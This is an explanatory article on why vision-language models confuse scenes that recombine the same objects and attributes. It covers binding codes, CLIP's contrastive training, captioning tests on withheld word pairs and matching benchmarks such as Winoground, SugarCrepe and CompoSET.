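# Why vision-language models confuse scenes that combine the same objects and attributes differently

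## What the failure is and how these models work

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images to text. Some describe pictures, some answer questions about them, and some score how well a sentence fits a picture. These models often recognise every object and attribute in a scene but attach an attribute to the wrong object. They also do worse on combinations that never occurred in their training data, even when every part is familiar.

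A scene with a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a scene with a blue square and a red circle, so a list of features can't distinguish them. To tell the scenes apart, a model must represent which colour goes with which shape. Representing which features belong to the same object is called binding. A binding error gives an object a feature that belongs to another object in the scene, for example reporting a blue circle in the second scene. People also make binding errors when they have to judge a display very quickly, as Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) recount in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*.

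Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, make the distinction exact with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code has one entry per feature, set to 1 if the feature is present. In the order red, blue, square, circle, both scenes have the feature code (1, 1, 1, 1). The object code has one entry per possible object. In the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, the scene with the red square has the object code (1, 0, 0, 1) and the scene with the blue square has (0, 1, 1, 0). The object code determines the feature code, but not vice versa.

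Huang and colleagues then define the binding information in a representation *Z* (the numbers a network holds about a scene) as the mutual information *I(O; Z)* between the object code *O* and *Z*. This is the number of bits by which knowing *Z* reduces the uncertainty about which objects are present. If the two scenes are equally likely and no others can occur, that uncertainty starts at one bit, and a representation that records only which features are present removes none of it. To compare models that differ in how well they recognise colours and shapes, Huang and colleagues also subtract the information that *Z* carries about the feature code.

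*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) defines binding in terms of behaviour, for models that score image-text pairs. Such a model recognises concepts if it scores every colour and shape in the scene above every colour and shape that is absent. It recognises objects if it scores every object in the scene above every absent combination. Binding requires both. For the scene with the red square and the blue circle, "red square" and "blue circle" must each outscore "red circle" and "blue square". A model that recognises concepts but not objects shows bag-of-words behaviour, meaning it responds to which concepts are present and ignores how they combine.

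Not every colour error is a binding error. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies images of several objects of the same kind, counts a wrong answer as a misbinding only if it matches another object in the group. By that rule, calling a red square blue is a misbinding if there is a blue circle beside it, but calling it green is not if nothing in the picture is green. An accuracy score treats both errors the same, although they point to different faults.

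### Confusing combinations and missing combinations

Compositional generalisation means handling a new combination of parts that each occurred in training. If a model's training images contain red squares, red circles and blue circles but no blue squares, and it calls a lone blue square a red square, it has failed to generalise. The model can't have confused the colours of two objects, because the image contains only one. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned about animals, body parts and motion and is then tested on a flying penguin.

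Conversely, a model may be trained on thousands of examples of all four coloured shapes and still swap the colours when two of the shapes appear together. A low score on a test with unfamiliar objects in crowded scenes could therefore come from either fault, and the two may need different remedies.

Researchers disagree about how the failure to bind relates to poor generalisation. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that the inability to bind is the underlying cause of poor generalisation, because a network that cannot represent objects separately has nothing to recombine. Campbell and colleagues instead describe a conflict between generalising and binding, because reusing the same features for every object helps a network with new combinations but also makes binding hard.

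### Adding features and multiplying them

A neural network represents an image as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each position in a list is called a unit. Suppose one pair of units represents colour, with red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), and a separate pair represents shape, with square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1).

The simplest way to represent a scene is to add up the vectors of its objects. For the scene with the red square and the blue circle, the colours add up to (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) and the shapes to (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). For the scene with the blue square and the red circle, the colours add up to (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1) and the shapes to (1, 1). The totals are identical, so no later stage of the network can tell the scenes apart. Recording each object's position as a third attribute does not help if the positions go into the same sum, because "left" plus "right" gives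 the same total in both scenes. Greff and colleagues give the example of a red apple and a green pear, which the sum cannot distinguish from a green apple and a red pear. Researchers call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe, and Greff and colleagues trace a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt's work of 1961.

Multiplying colour by shape before adding keeps the scenes apart. For each object, take every colour entry times every shape entry and write the results as a matrix, with rows for red and blue and columns for square and circle. Summing over the two objects gives

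$$
\text{red square + blue circle: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

$$
\text{blue square + red circle: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Each cell of the matrix stands for one combination, so the matrix is the object code rearranged. Uselis and colleagues find product terms of this kind in small trained models that bind well.

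The sum is an example of a compositional code, which reuses the same units for a feature whichever object has it. The matrix is a conjunctive code, which has a separate unit or pattern for each combination of features. With two colours and two shapes, both codes need four units, but the conjunctive code grows much faster as attributes are added. Three attributes with 50 values each need 3 × 50 = 150 units if every value has its own unit, and 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 if every combination does. A fourth such attribute raises these figures to 200 and 6.25 million.

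Besides being large, a code with a separate unit for each combination handles unseen combinations poorly. If no blue square occurs in training, the unit for "blue square" never becomes active, so training never sets its outgoing connections. In a compositional code, the connections from the units for "blue" and "square" will already have been trained on other objects.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) made the general form of this argument in *Distributed Representations*. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, which changes the connections of the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's expectations about gorillas shift too, without any extra mechanism. The network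 therefore applies what it has learned about familiar parts to new combinations of them.

Hinton and colleagues also described a drawback of this. If "chimpanzee" and "onion" are two patterns over the same units, the network can hardly hold both at once. Their solution was to use a separate group of units for each role, one for whoever does the liking and another for whatever is liked. A sentence supplies such roles, but two shapes side by side do not. In their other example, which is closer to vision, one group of units records the horizontal position of a dot and another its vertical position. When a second dot appears, two units are active in each group, and nothing in the representation specifies "what goes with what". They note that the problem barely arises in an ordinary computer program, because each dot gets its own record in memory.

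A network can use a code between one unit per feature and one unit per combination. The 2001 conference paper *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* argues that the number of units explodes only if each combination has its own unit. If each unit instead responds in varying degrees to many combinations, a modest number of units can distinguish a great many scenes. This is correct, so 125,000 units are needed only for the crudest conjunctive code. But Hinton and colleagues had already pointed out that broadly tuned units work only when few things are present at once. In a crowded display, many different arrangements produce the same pattern of activity.

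### Captioning models and attention

How much of the binding survives also depends on how a model gets from pixels to words, and three designs matter for the evidence. The oldest is the captioning model, which writes a description of an image word by word. Its image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and its decoder turns those vectors into words. Several early systems compressed the picture into a single vector. The model in *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) kept a set of vectors *a*₁ to *a*<sub>L</sub>, one for each of *L* parts of the image. Its decoder was a recurrent network, which carries a running memory from one word to the next. It computes each word from that memory, the previous word and a context vector that summarises the relevant part of the picture.

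The context vector comes from attention. Attention is a weighted average whose weights the network works out afresh each time. Before producing word *t*, the network gives every region *i* a score *e*<sub>ti</sub>, which depends on the region's vector and on the decoder's memory so far. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and averages the region vectors with those weights:

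$$
\alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \exp(e_{tk})}, \qquad z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_{ti}\, a_i
$$

Here *α*<sub>ti</sub> is the weight of region *i* and *z*<sub>t</sub> is the context vector. If a picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the features are ordered red, blue, square, circle, the left region has the vector (1, 0, 1, 0) and the right region (0, 1, 0, 1). Scores of 2.2 and 0 become weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the context vector is (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1), in which red and square dominate. Equal scores give (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the same as for a blue square and a red circle. Attention therefore keeps objects apart only while its weights concentrate on one object at a time. Xu and colleagues also built a "hard" version, whose context vector uses only one region, drawn at random according to the weights.

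### Dual encoders and the contrastive loss

A dual encoder turns an image and a text into one vector each and scores their match by the angle between the vectors. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words a caption contained, not their order. So they chose the easier task of predicting which caption, as a whole, belongs to which image.

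Training proceeds in batches. From *N* images and their *N* captions, the two encoders produce 2*N* vectors, and the model scores all *N* × *N* pairings. *N* of these are right and *N*² − *N* are wrong. Training raises the similarity of the right pairings and lowers that of the wrong ones. *VeCLIP* (2023), a later paper on training CLIP with richer captions, writes the loss for the images as follows (leaving out a step that randomly alters each image):

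$$
L_I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_I^{\,i}, f_T^{\,i})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_I^{\,i}, f_T^{\,k})/\tau\big)}
$$

Here *f*<sub>I</sub><sup>i</sup> is the vector of image *i* and *f*<sub>T</sub><sup>k</sup> is the vector of caption *k*, both scaled to length one. The function sim is their similarity, which in CLIP is the cosine of the angle between them. The temperature *τ* is a positive number adjusted during training, and the smaller it is, the more a given difference in similarity counts. The fraction is the right caption's share of the total. A matching loss *L*<sub>T</sub> compares each caption with all the images, and the final loss is the average (*L*<sub>I</sub> + *L*<sub>T</sub>)/2.

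Suppose an image has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the only other caption in the batch. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the softmax gives the right caption a probability of about 0.95, and the image adds 0.06 to the loss. If the two similarities were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the image would add 0.69. CLIP's training batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions.

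The toy codes show how scoring can fail. If both encoders add up features, the image of the red square and blue circle has the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the right caption and the one with the colours exchanged. Both captions get a cosine of 1, so the scores can't distinguish them. If both encoders multiply features, the image vector is (1, 0, 0, 1), the right caption scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. The two encoders also have to use the same code. Even if the image encoder separates the scenes perfectly, the model can't pick the right caption when the text encoder gives both captions the same vector.

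### Generative vision-language models

Most assistants that answer questions about photographs use another design, the generative vision-language model, which is a language model that receives an image as a sequence of patch tokens and produces text. Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how an encoder produces these tokens. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, or patches, and turns each patch's pixels into a vector. A transformer, a network built from layers of attention, then updates the vectors. In every layer, each patch takes a weighted average over the other patches, so its vector comes to reflect its surroundings as well as its own pixels. Many image encoders, including some versions of CLIP, also produce a summary token, a single vector for the whole image. A dual encoder matches texts against a single vector like this, while a generative model usually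 takes the patch tokens.

A connector then converts each patch token into a vector of the same size as the ones the language model uses for words. In *LLaVA*, the model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the connector was one trainable matrix applied to the output of CLIP's image encoder. Many later models keep this basic layout. The converted patch tokens join the words of the user's question in one sequence, and the language model continues the sequence in the ordinary way, one token at a time. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, write the probability of an answer as

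$$
P(y_0, \dots, y_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=0}^{n} P(y_i \mid v, x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})
$$

where *v* stands for all the patch tokens, *x* for the words of the question, and *y*₀ to *y*<sub>n</sub> for the words of the answer. Training adjusts the model to make the known answers more probable. The patch tokens themselves do not enter the loss, so the model learns about the image only through what the text requires.

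Language models normally let each token draw only on earlier ones, which suits text. In an image, this rule prevents a patch at the top left from drawing on one at the bottom right. Shapourian and colleagues removed the restriction for patch tokens in their model. Other designs differ more. Flamingo, an earlier system, feeds image information to the text tokens through a separate attention step, and some recent models drop the image encoder and process patches and words in a single network.

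A generative model doesn't have to fit the whole scene into a single vector, because the language model can attend to the patch tokens for the square while it writes "square". Some patches are still merged. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, then averages neighbouring patches to get 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, each covering 56 × 56 pixels. Averaging is addition followed by division, the same operation that erased the difference between the two scenes above. It does less harm here than in the toy example, because the patches have already exchanged information through attention and their vectors need not be plain lists of features.

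## Captioning models tested on unseen combinations

Researchers first measured the difficulty with new combinations in captioning models that are now obsolete. The results below, from 2016 to 2022, are therefore historical, but the testing method is still used.

An ordinary test uses a random share of the images, held back from training. If the training set contains a thousand white dogs, the test set contains a few more, and a model can do well by repeating familiar descriptions. A compositional split instead divides the data by content. To withhold "white dog", the experimenter removes every training image whose caption combines the two words, keeps the images of white cats and black dogs, and tests the model on images of white dogs. The training data then includes both concepts but not their combination.

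### Triples instead of sentences

In *Learning to generalize to new compositions in image understanding* (2016), Atzmon, Berant and colleagues built such a split from COCO, a large collection of photographs with up to five human captions each. Because a photograph has many acceptable descriptions, they reduced each caption to a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (man, ride, horse). They then used 80% of the distinct triples for training and the other 20% for testing, so that no triple appeared in both.

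They compared two models. One was *Show, Attend and Tell*, the recurrent captioner described above, with its decoder retrained to produce triples. The other gave every candidate triple (*s*, *r*, *o*) a score:

$$
f(s,r,o) = w_S f_S(s) + w_R f_R(r) + w_O f_O(o) + w_{SR} f_{SR}(s,r) + w_{RO} f_{RO}(r,o)
$$

Here *f*<sub>S</sub>, *f*<sub>O</sub> and *f*<sub>R</sub> measure how well the subject, object and relation fit what a recognition network detects in the image. The last two terms measure how often the words of each pair occur together in the training captions, and the *w*'s are learned weights. Since no term depends on all three words at once, this structured model can't memorise whole triples.

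On COCO's ordinary split, the structured model's top answer matched a human triple for 10.6% of images and the recurrent model's for 9.4%. On new combinations, the structured model matched 6.0% and the recurrent model 0.85%. The recurrent model had memorised more of its training data, matching 15% of training images against 8.3% for the structured model. Making the recurrent model smaller did not close the gap on new combinations.

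The sevenfold figure needs careful interpretation. All the percentages are low, partly because an answer counted only if it matched an annotator's words. A new triple can also consist of familiar pairs, which directly helps the structured model through its pair terms. For example, "man ride" and "ride elephant" may both occur in training when "man ride elephant" does not. A version that used no image features to choose the relation still scored 4.8%. Atzmon and colleagues suspected that recurrent captioners depend too strongly on the statistics of their training text. Their own model also depended on such statistics, but for smaller pieces that it could recombine.

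### Twenty-four withheld pairs

Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*, went back to full sentences. They chose 24 pairs of an adjective or verb with a noun, including "black cat", "small plane" and "ride woman" (a woman riding), and grouped synonyms so that "tiny plane" also counted as "small plane". They made four training sets, each without six of the pairs. No set lost more than 5% of the original 82,783 images.

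Recall@5 allows for differences in how people describe pictures. When at least one of an image's five human captions contains the pair, on average only 1.57 of the five do. Each model therefore wrote five captions per image, and Recall@5 is the share of test images for which at least one of the model's five captions contains the pair. The adjective or verb must also attach grammatically to the noun, so "a white cat beside a dog" does not count as "white dog".

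The table gives Recall@5 in per cent. Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention is a stronger recurrent captioner from 2018 that attends to regions proposed by an object detector. The last column gives the scores for the same architecture trained with nothing withheld.

| Withheld pair | Show, Attend and Tell | Bottom-Up and Top-Down | Joint model with re-ranking | Nothing withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
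| Colour of a person or animal | 3.7 | 5.4 | 13.8 | 42.7 |
| Colour of an inanimate object | 10.5 | 10.9 | 26.0 | 38.7 |
| Size of a person or animal | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| Size of an inanimate object | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 33.3 |
| Verb with an object | 1.6 | 11.6 | 20.3 | 39.6 |
| Verb without an object | 2.2 | 10.3 | 16.9 | 39.5 |
| All pairs | 3.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 33.3 |

The 6.5% should be compared with 33.3% rather than 100%, because even a model that has seen the pair in training often mentions something else. The model trained on all the data reached 75.2% when all five annotators used the pair.

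The failing captions usually named the objects correctly but left out the adjective or gave a different property, such as "white and green airplane" where the test looked for "small plane". For a man eating, one caption described a man sitting with a plate of food. These are omissions and substitutions, not binding errors. Recall@5 can't distinguish them from binding errors, since a caption that leaves out "white" scores the same as one that calls the white dog black.

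Size words were also hard because the model needs to know the usual size of each kind of thing. A large mouse, for example, is large only for a mouse. An object's area in the photograph helps little, since cats that annotators called big filled about as many pixels as cats they called small. The 33.3% for inanimate objects when no combinations were withheld from training may reflect how often annotators call trucks big.

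### Generating captions and ranking them

Nikolaus and colleagues also tested a model that only ranks existing captions by their similarity to an image, much as a dual encoder does. For each image, it had to find the five correct captions among those of 1,000 other images. It scored 46.3% when the pairs were withheld from training and 47.0% when they were included. They concluded from this small difference that captioning models fail on unseen pairs mainly because of how they generate language. A decoder learns to give high probability to each next word in its training captions. If "dog" never follows "white" in those captions, the decoder gives that sequence a low probability even when the image shows a white dog.

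However, the ranking test was easier than it looks. Every wrong caption contained only one of the two concepts, so a model could pass by checking that both words were present. No wrong caption, for example, included both "white" and "dog" but used "white" to describe something else. The result is good evidence that the ranking model generalised to new pairs, but a model that treated captions as bags of words could have done as well.

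Their remedy combined the two abilities in one network. The network learned to predict the next word of a caption and, at the same time, to minimise a ranking loss:

$$
L_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; \alpha + u - c) + \max(0,\; \alpha + v - c)
$$

Here *c* is the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption, *u* is the highest similarity between that image and any wrong caption, and *v* is the highest similarity between that caption and any wrong image. Negative terms count as zero. The loss is zero only when *c* exceeds both *u* and *v* by at least the margin *α*. For example, if *α* is 0.2, *c* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.4, the term containing *u* adds 0.1 to the loss.

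The network generated 100 candidate captions for each image by keeping the most probable word sequences at each step, and the ranking component then reordered them by their similarity to the image. Joint training without reordering left Recall@5 unchanged at 6.5%, while reordering raised it to 13.2%, so the decoder had already produced many of the right captions but had given them too little probability to reach the top five. Reordering raised recall for "red bus" from 29.7% to 48.7%. Recall for "small plane" stayed at zero, compared with 39.2% when no pairs were withheld from training, so reordering recovered only part of what training on the pairs would have given.

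### Why ordinary caption scores hide the failure

Standard scores such as BLEU and CIDEr measure how much a caption's word sequences overlap with those in human captions. On an ordinary split, the test images repeat combinations seen in training, so these scores can't show whether a model can describe new ones. They are also unreliable on a compositional split, because most human captions of a white dog don't mention that it is white, and a caption that does can lose overlap. The reordering that doubled recall lowered CIDEr from 97.0 to 92.7.

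*Combine to Describe* (Pantazopoulos, Suglia and Eshghi, 2022) showed the conflict directly by giving a transformer captioner the usual second stage of training, which uses the CIDEr score as the reward. On images of six withheld pairs, CIDEr rose from 105.9 to 116.1 while Recall@5 fell from 11.8% to 7.5%. Recall for the single most probable caption barely changed, so the drop came from the other four captions, as the five had become more alike.

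Captioners also mention objects that are not in the picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured this on a split in which the pairs of objects in the test captions never occurred together in training. One attention-based captioner named an absent object in 11.3% of its captions, up from 8.4% on the ordinary split. To look for the cause, they trained a language model to predict each word from the preceding words, without any image. The captioners that invented the most objects tended to make the errors this language model would make. CIDEr was again misleading, because using it as the training reward raised the same captioner's CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 on the ordinary split but also raised the share of captions with an absent object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

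Some newer scores check attributes explicitly, but not always for each object. *SC-Captioner* (2025) points out that the CAPTURE metric matches attributes regardless of the object they describe, so a caption that swapped the colours of a red square and a blue circle would lose no attribute points. *SC-Captioner* therefore matches attributes only between the same or similar objects. *GPIC* (2026), a large image collection, includes instructions for a language model to grade captions, with attribute binding as a separate criterion. A caption that calls a red car blue gets zero even if nothing else in the picture is blue, so the criterion covers plain colour errors as well as misbindings.

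### Planning a caption's syntax

If a decoder relies on familiar word sequences, choosing each word's part of speech first may help. Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *The Role of Syntactic Planning in Compositional Image Captioning*, trained captioners to produce a part-of-speech tag before each word, so that "white dog" becomes "[adjective] white [noun] dog". Once the decoder has chosen the noun tag, it needs to compare only nouns, and "dog" no longer directly follows "white".

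Recall@5 on the same 24 pairs rose by about two points in each of three models, from 9.2% to 11.1%, from 13.5% to 15.4% and from 10.1% to 12.1%. In preliminary tests on one model, a meaningless dummy tag raised recall from 9.5% to 10.5%, while real tags raised it to 11.8%. Over a third of the gain therefore came from separating neighbouring words, which supports the view that the decoder was reproducing learned sequences. Planning hardly helped with the sizes of people and animals, where recall stayed below 1%.

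In the same experiments, general progress in captioning helped little with unseen combinations. A transformer captioner scored 115.7 on CIDEr and the older recurrent model 94.4, but the transformer was only about one point better on the withheld pairs.

### Rare combinations in generative models

Generative vision-language models learn from so many images that removing every example of a combination, such as a white dog, is rarely practical, and outsiders can't do it at all for a closed model. Smaller experiments can still keep test combinations out of the training data. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), for example, reserves 20% of the combinations of object properties for testing and trains on progressively smaller shares of the rest. For large models, researchers look for combinations that are rare or unexpected. They also tend to ask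 questions instead of requesting captions, because a caption can leave out the adjective.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured rarity in the 400 million captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset for training models like CLIP. For two words they computed the pointwise mutual information:

$$
\text{pmi}(c_1, c_2) = \log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}
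$$

The numerator is the probability that the words occur in the same caption, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. If one word appears in 1% of captions and the other in 2%, the denominator is 0.02%. A pair that appears in 0.04% of captions then has a value of log 2, or about 0.69, and a pair that appears in less than 0.02% has a negative value. A pair of rare words can therefore be rare without having a negative value.

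Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA, the generative model described above, with a CLIP image encoder that had learned from these captions. On two standard sets of questions about photographs, it was about 15 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of questions with the most strongly associated words than on the 5% with the most weakly associated words. CLIP alone showed a similar gap when it classified images. But the LLaVA result is a correlation, and they computed the association from the words of the question and the correct answer together, so a strongly associated answer is also easier to guess without the image. Consistent with this, LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in a question commonly occur together, at least among questions whose correct answer was "yes".

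Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Pixels Versus Priors*. They recoloured 575 objects to conflict with expectation, making strawberries blue, for example, and asked three generative models questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" The models were right 82–84% of the time, compared with 82–87% on the original pictures, and most errors were between similar shades such as gold and orange. In the middle layers, the most probable answer was sometimes the usual colour, but it changed to the colour in the image in later layers. So these models can report an unusual colour on a single object when asked for it. This is much easier than the task the 2019 captioners failed, because the question specifies which property to mention.

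Unusual numbers of parts are much harder, even for recent models. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They asked 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, to count the parts. Mean accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of the errors on altered images, the model gave the usual number. Each question concerned one subject, so these errors can occur without any confusion between objects.

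The results also complicate the older explanation that word sequences cause the errors. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, and Alzahrani and colleagues concluded that recognising the subject in the image is enough to trigger the usual answer. The language model could still be responsible, because it could recognise a parrot from the patch tokens and answer from what it learned about parrots in text. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images had been digitally altered. Reasoning before the answer raised accuracy by 3.8 points in the four models tested with it.

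## What matching tests show and how they mislead

A captioning model can avoid a binding error by leaving out the adjective, as the models of 2019 often did. Matching tests don't allow this, because the model has to score or choose among given pairings of pictures and captions. Much of the evidence that vision-language models bind badly comes from such tests. Several early tests had flaws that let a model do well without binding anything, and researchers have repaired these over the years. A less noticed flaw can make a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones look as if it prefers the wrong ones.

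### Two images and two captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four specialists wrote the captions and searched the Getty Images library for photographs to fit them. A model that registers only which words occur cannot tell the captions apart.

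Let *s*<sub>ci</sub> be the score a model gives to caption *c* with image *i*. The right pairings are then *s*₁₁ and *s*₂₂, and the wrong ones are *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₁. An item counts towards the text score if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption. It counts towards the image score if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other image. For the group score, it must pass both tests:

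$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{text:} \quad & s_{11} > s_{21} \ \text{ and } \ s_{22} > s_{12} \\
\text{image:} \quad & s_{11} > s_{12} \ \text{ and } \ s_{22} > s_{21} \\
\text{group:} \quad & \min(s_{11}, s_{22}) > \max(s_{12}, s_{21})
\end{aligned}
$$

With random scores, each comparison is a coin flip. The text score and the image score each require two correct comparisons, so chance is 25% for both. Chance for the group score is 16.7%, not 25% of 25%, because the two tests use the same four numbers. Those numbers have 24 possible rankings, and the two right pairings take the top two places in 4 of them.

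For the human baseline, Thrush and colleagues showed crowd workers one image and one caption at a time and asked whether they matched. At least ten people judged each pairing, and its score was the share who said yes. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) reports these results alongside those of many models, including the two in this table (in per cent). VQAScore turns the caption into a yes-or-no question about the image and uses the probability that a large question-answering model assigns to "yes" as the score.

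| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5-XXL) | 60.8 | 55.3 | 44.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 30.8 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

CLIP's text score is a little above chance, but its image and group scores are well below it.

Many Winoground items test something other than composition. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) examined all 400 in *Why is Winoground Hard?* and found only 171 without a complicating factor. Others required outside knowledge, had odd pictures or wording, or depended on a detail too small or blurred for a low-resolution model. Some had a caption that fitted both pictures, so even a perfect judge who saw one pairing at a time could fail. In another group, the captions share words but describe unrelated things, because one of them uses an idiom such as "fishing for compliments".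 These items don't require composition, and they were the only group on which CLIP beat chance on all three scores. On the 38 items with hard-to-see details, its group score was zero.

Diwan and colleagues then had models rank all 800 Winoground images for each caption. CLIP put the right image first for 32.9% of captions and among the top two for 54.4%. LXMERT, an older model trained on far fewer images, put it first for 5.9%. So CLIP often found the right pair of images but failed to choose between them, while LXMERT rarely found the pair. Their group scores on Winoground hardly differ, so you can't tell from a low group score which of the two problems a model has.

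When Diwan and colleagues rewrote the captions so that the two captions of an item no longer shared all their words, the models' text representations separated them easily, but matching did not improve. The wording therefore did not seem to be the only problem, and the researchers suspected the step that relates text to image.

### Wrong captions that need no picture

Winoground is small because people made every item by hand. The ARO benchmark of 2022, named after attribution, relation and order, has far more items because a program makes the wrong captions. It takes an existing photograph with its caption and exchanges words or scrambles their order. (The paper that introduced ARO also offered an explanation for the failures, based on a shortcut in training, which the next section examines.)

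The rules that generate ARO's false captions often produce text that nobody would write. If the true caption is "a woman eating soup", swapping the nouns gives "soup eating a woman", which a language model can reject without seeing the photograph. A good score on ARO may therefore reflect the ability to recognize plausible sentences.

SugarCrepe (2023) corrects a flaw in earlier tests, which gave an advantage to models that read only the text. Each item has one image and two captions, so random guessing scores 50%. The wrong caption adds a detail, replaces one or swaps two. A language model writes fluent wrong captions, people check them, and a balancing step removes the advantage of text-only models.

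Gomes and colleagues broke the scores down by type of change and found that some changes were harder than others. A small version of CLIP was right 93.6% of the time when the wrong caption replaced an object with one that isn't in the picture, but only 68.0% of the time when the caption swapped two attributes and 61.2% when it swapped two objects. Only the swaps test binding, since a model can reject a replaced object just by noticing that it isn't in the picture. The average over all seven kinds of change, 77.1%, is therefore a poor measure of binding. VQAScore did better but also found swaps harder, scoring 97.6% on replaced objects and 82.9% on swapped ones. People scored between 97% and 100% on every kind of change.

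Each SugarCrepe item has only one image, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would pick the right picture for a caption. A model that favors one caption's wording can also get an item right or wrong regardless of the picture. In Winoground, each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other, so a fixed preference for one caption gives no advantage. Later benchmarks returned to this format. BiVLC, for example, takes wrong captions like SugarCrepe's and adds a generated picture for each.

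The added picture usually shows a different scene. An image generator asked for a man with a blue umbrella instead of a red one will also change the man, the street and the light. Delisle and Perona (2026) report in *CompoSET* that about 97% of the pixels differ between the two images of a pair in Winoground, BiVLC and similar tests. They suspected that models were using these accidental differences, so they built a test without them.

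### One small change in a crowded scene

CompoSET, released in October 2026, has 80 base scenes, each with about 22 altered copies. Every copy differs from its base image in one respect, such as the colour of a tin, the number of cups or the pose of a person. This gives 1,776 pairs, in which 8% of the pixels change on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenes and captions, and an image model from Google rendered the pictures. One of the two researchers checked every candidate and discarded 511 of 2,287, for instance because another object had moved. Each pair has short, medium and long captions, and at each length the two images' captions differ only in the phrase that describes the edit.

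Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders, and none reached the chance group score of 16.7%. The best, Google's SigLIP-2 SO400M/14, scored 13.9%, with a confidence interval of 12.4% to 15.5%. CLIP B/32, a small version of CLIP, came last with 4.4%. SigLIP-2 SO400M/14 scores 49.5% on BiVLC and 84.3% on SugarCrepe.

The table gives group scores (in per cent) for some of the 16 kinds of edit. NegCLIP is CLIP B/32 trained further on captions with swapped phrases. DreamLIP was trained on 30 million images with detailed machine-written captions. Several shorter captions taken from each detailed one also counted as correct.

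| Edit | CLIP B/32 | NegCLIP B/32 | DreamLIP B/16 | SigLIP-2 SO400M/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one colour | 20.4 | 30.6 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Swap two colours | 2.2 | 3.2 | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| Change one material | 1.7 | 4.3 | 12.2 | 13.7 |
| Swap two materials | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Change an action | 7.9 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 48.8 |
| Change a count | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Add or remove an object | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
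| Swap two positions | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| All edits | 4.4 | 7.0 | 13.7 | 13.9 |

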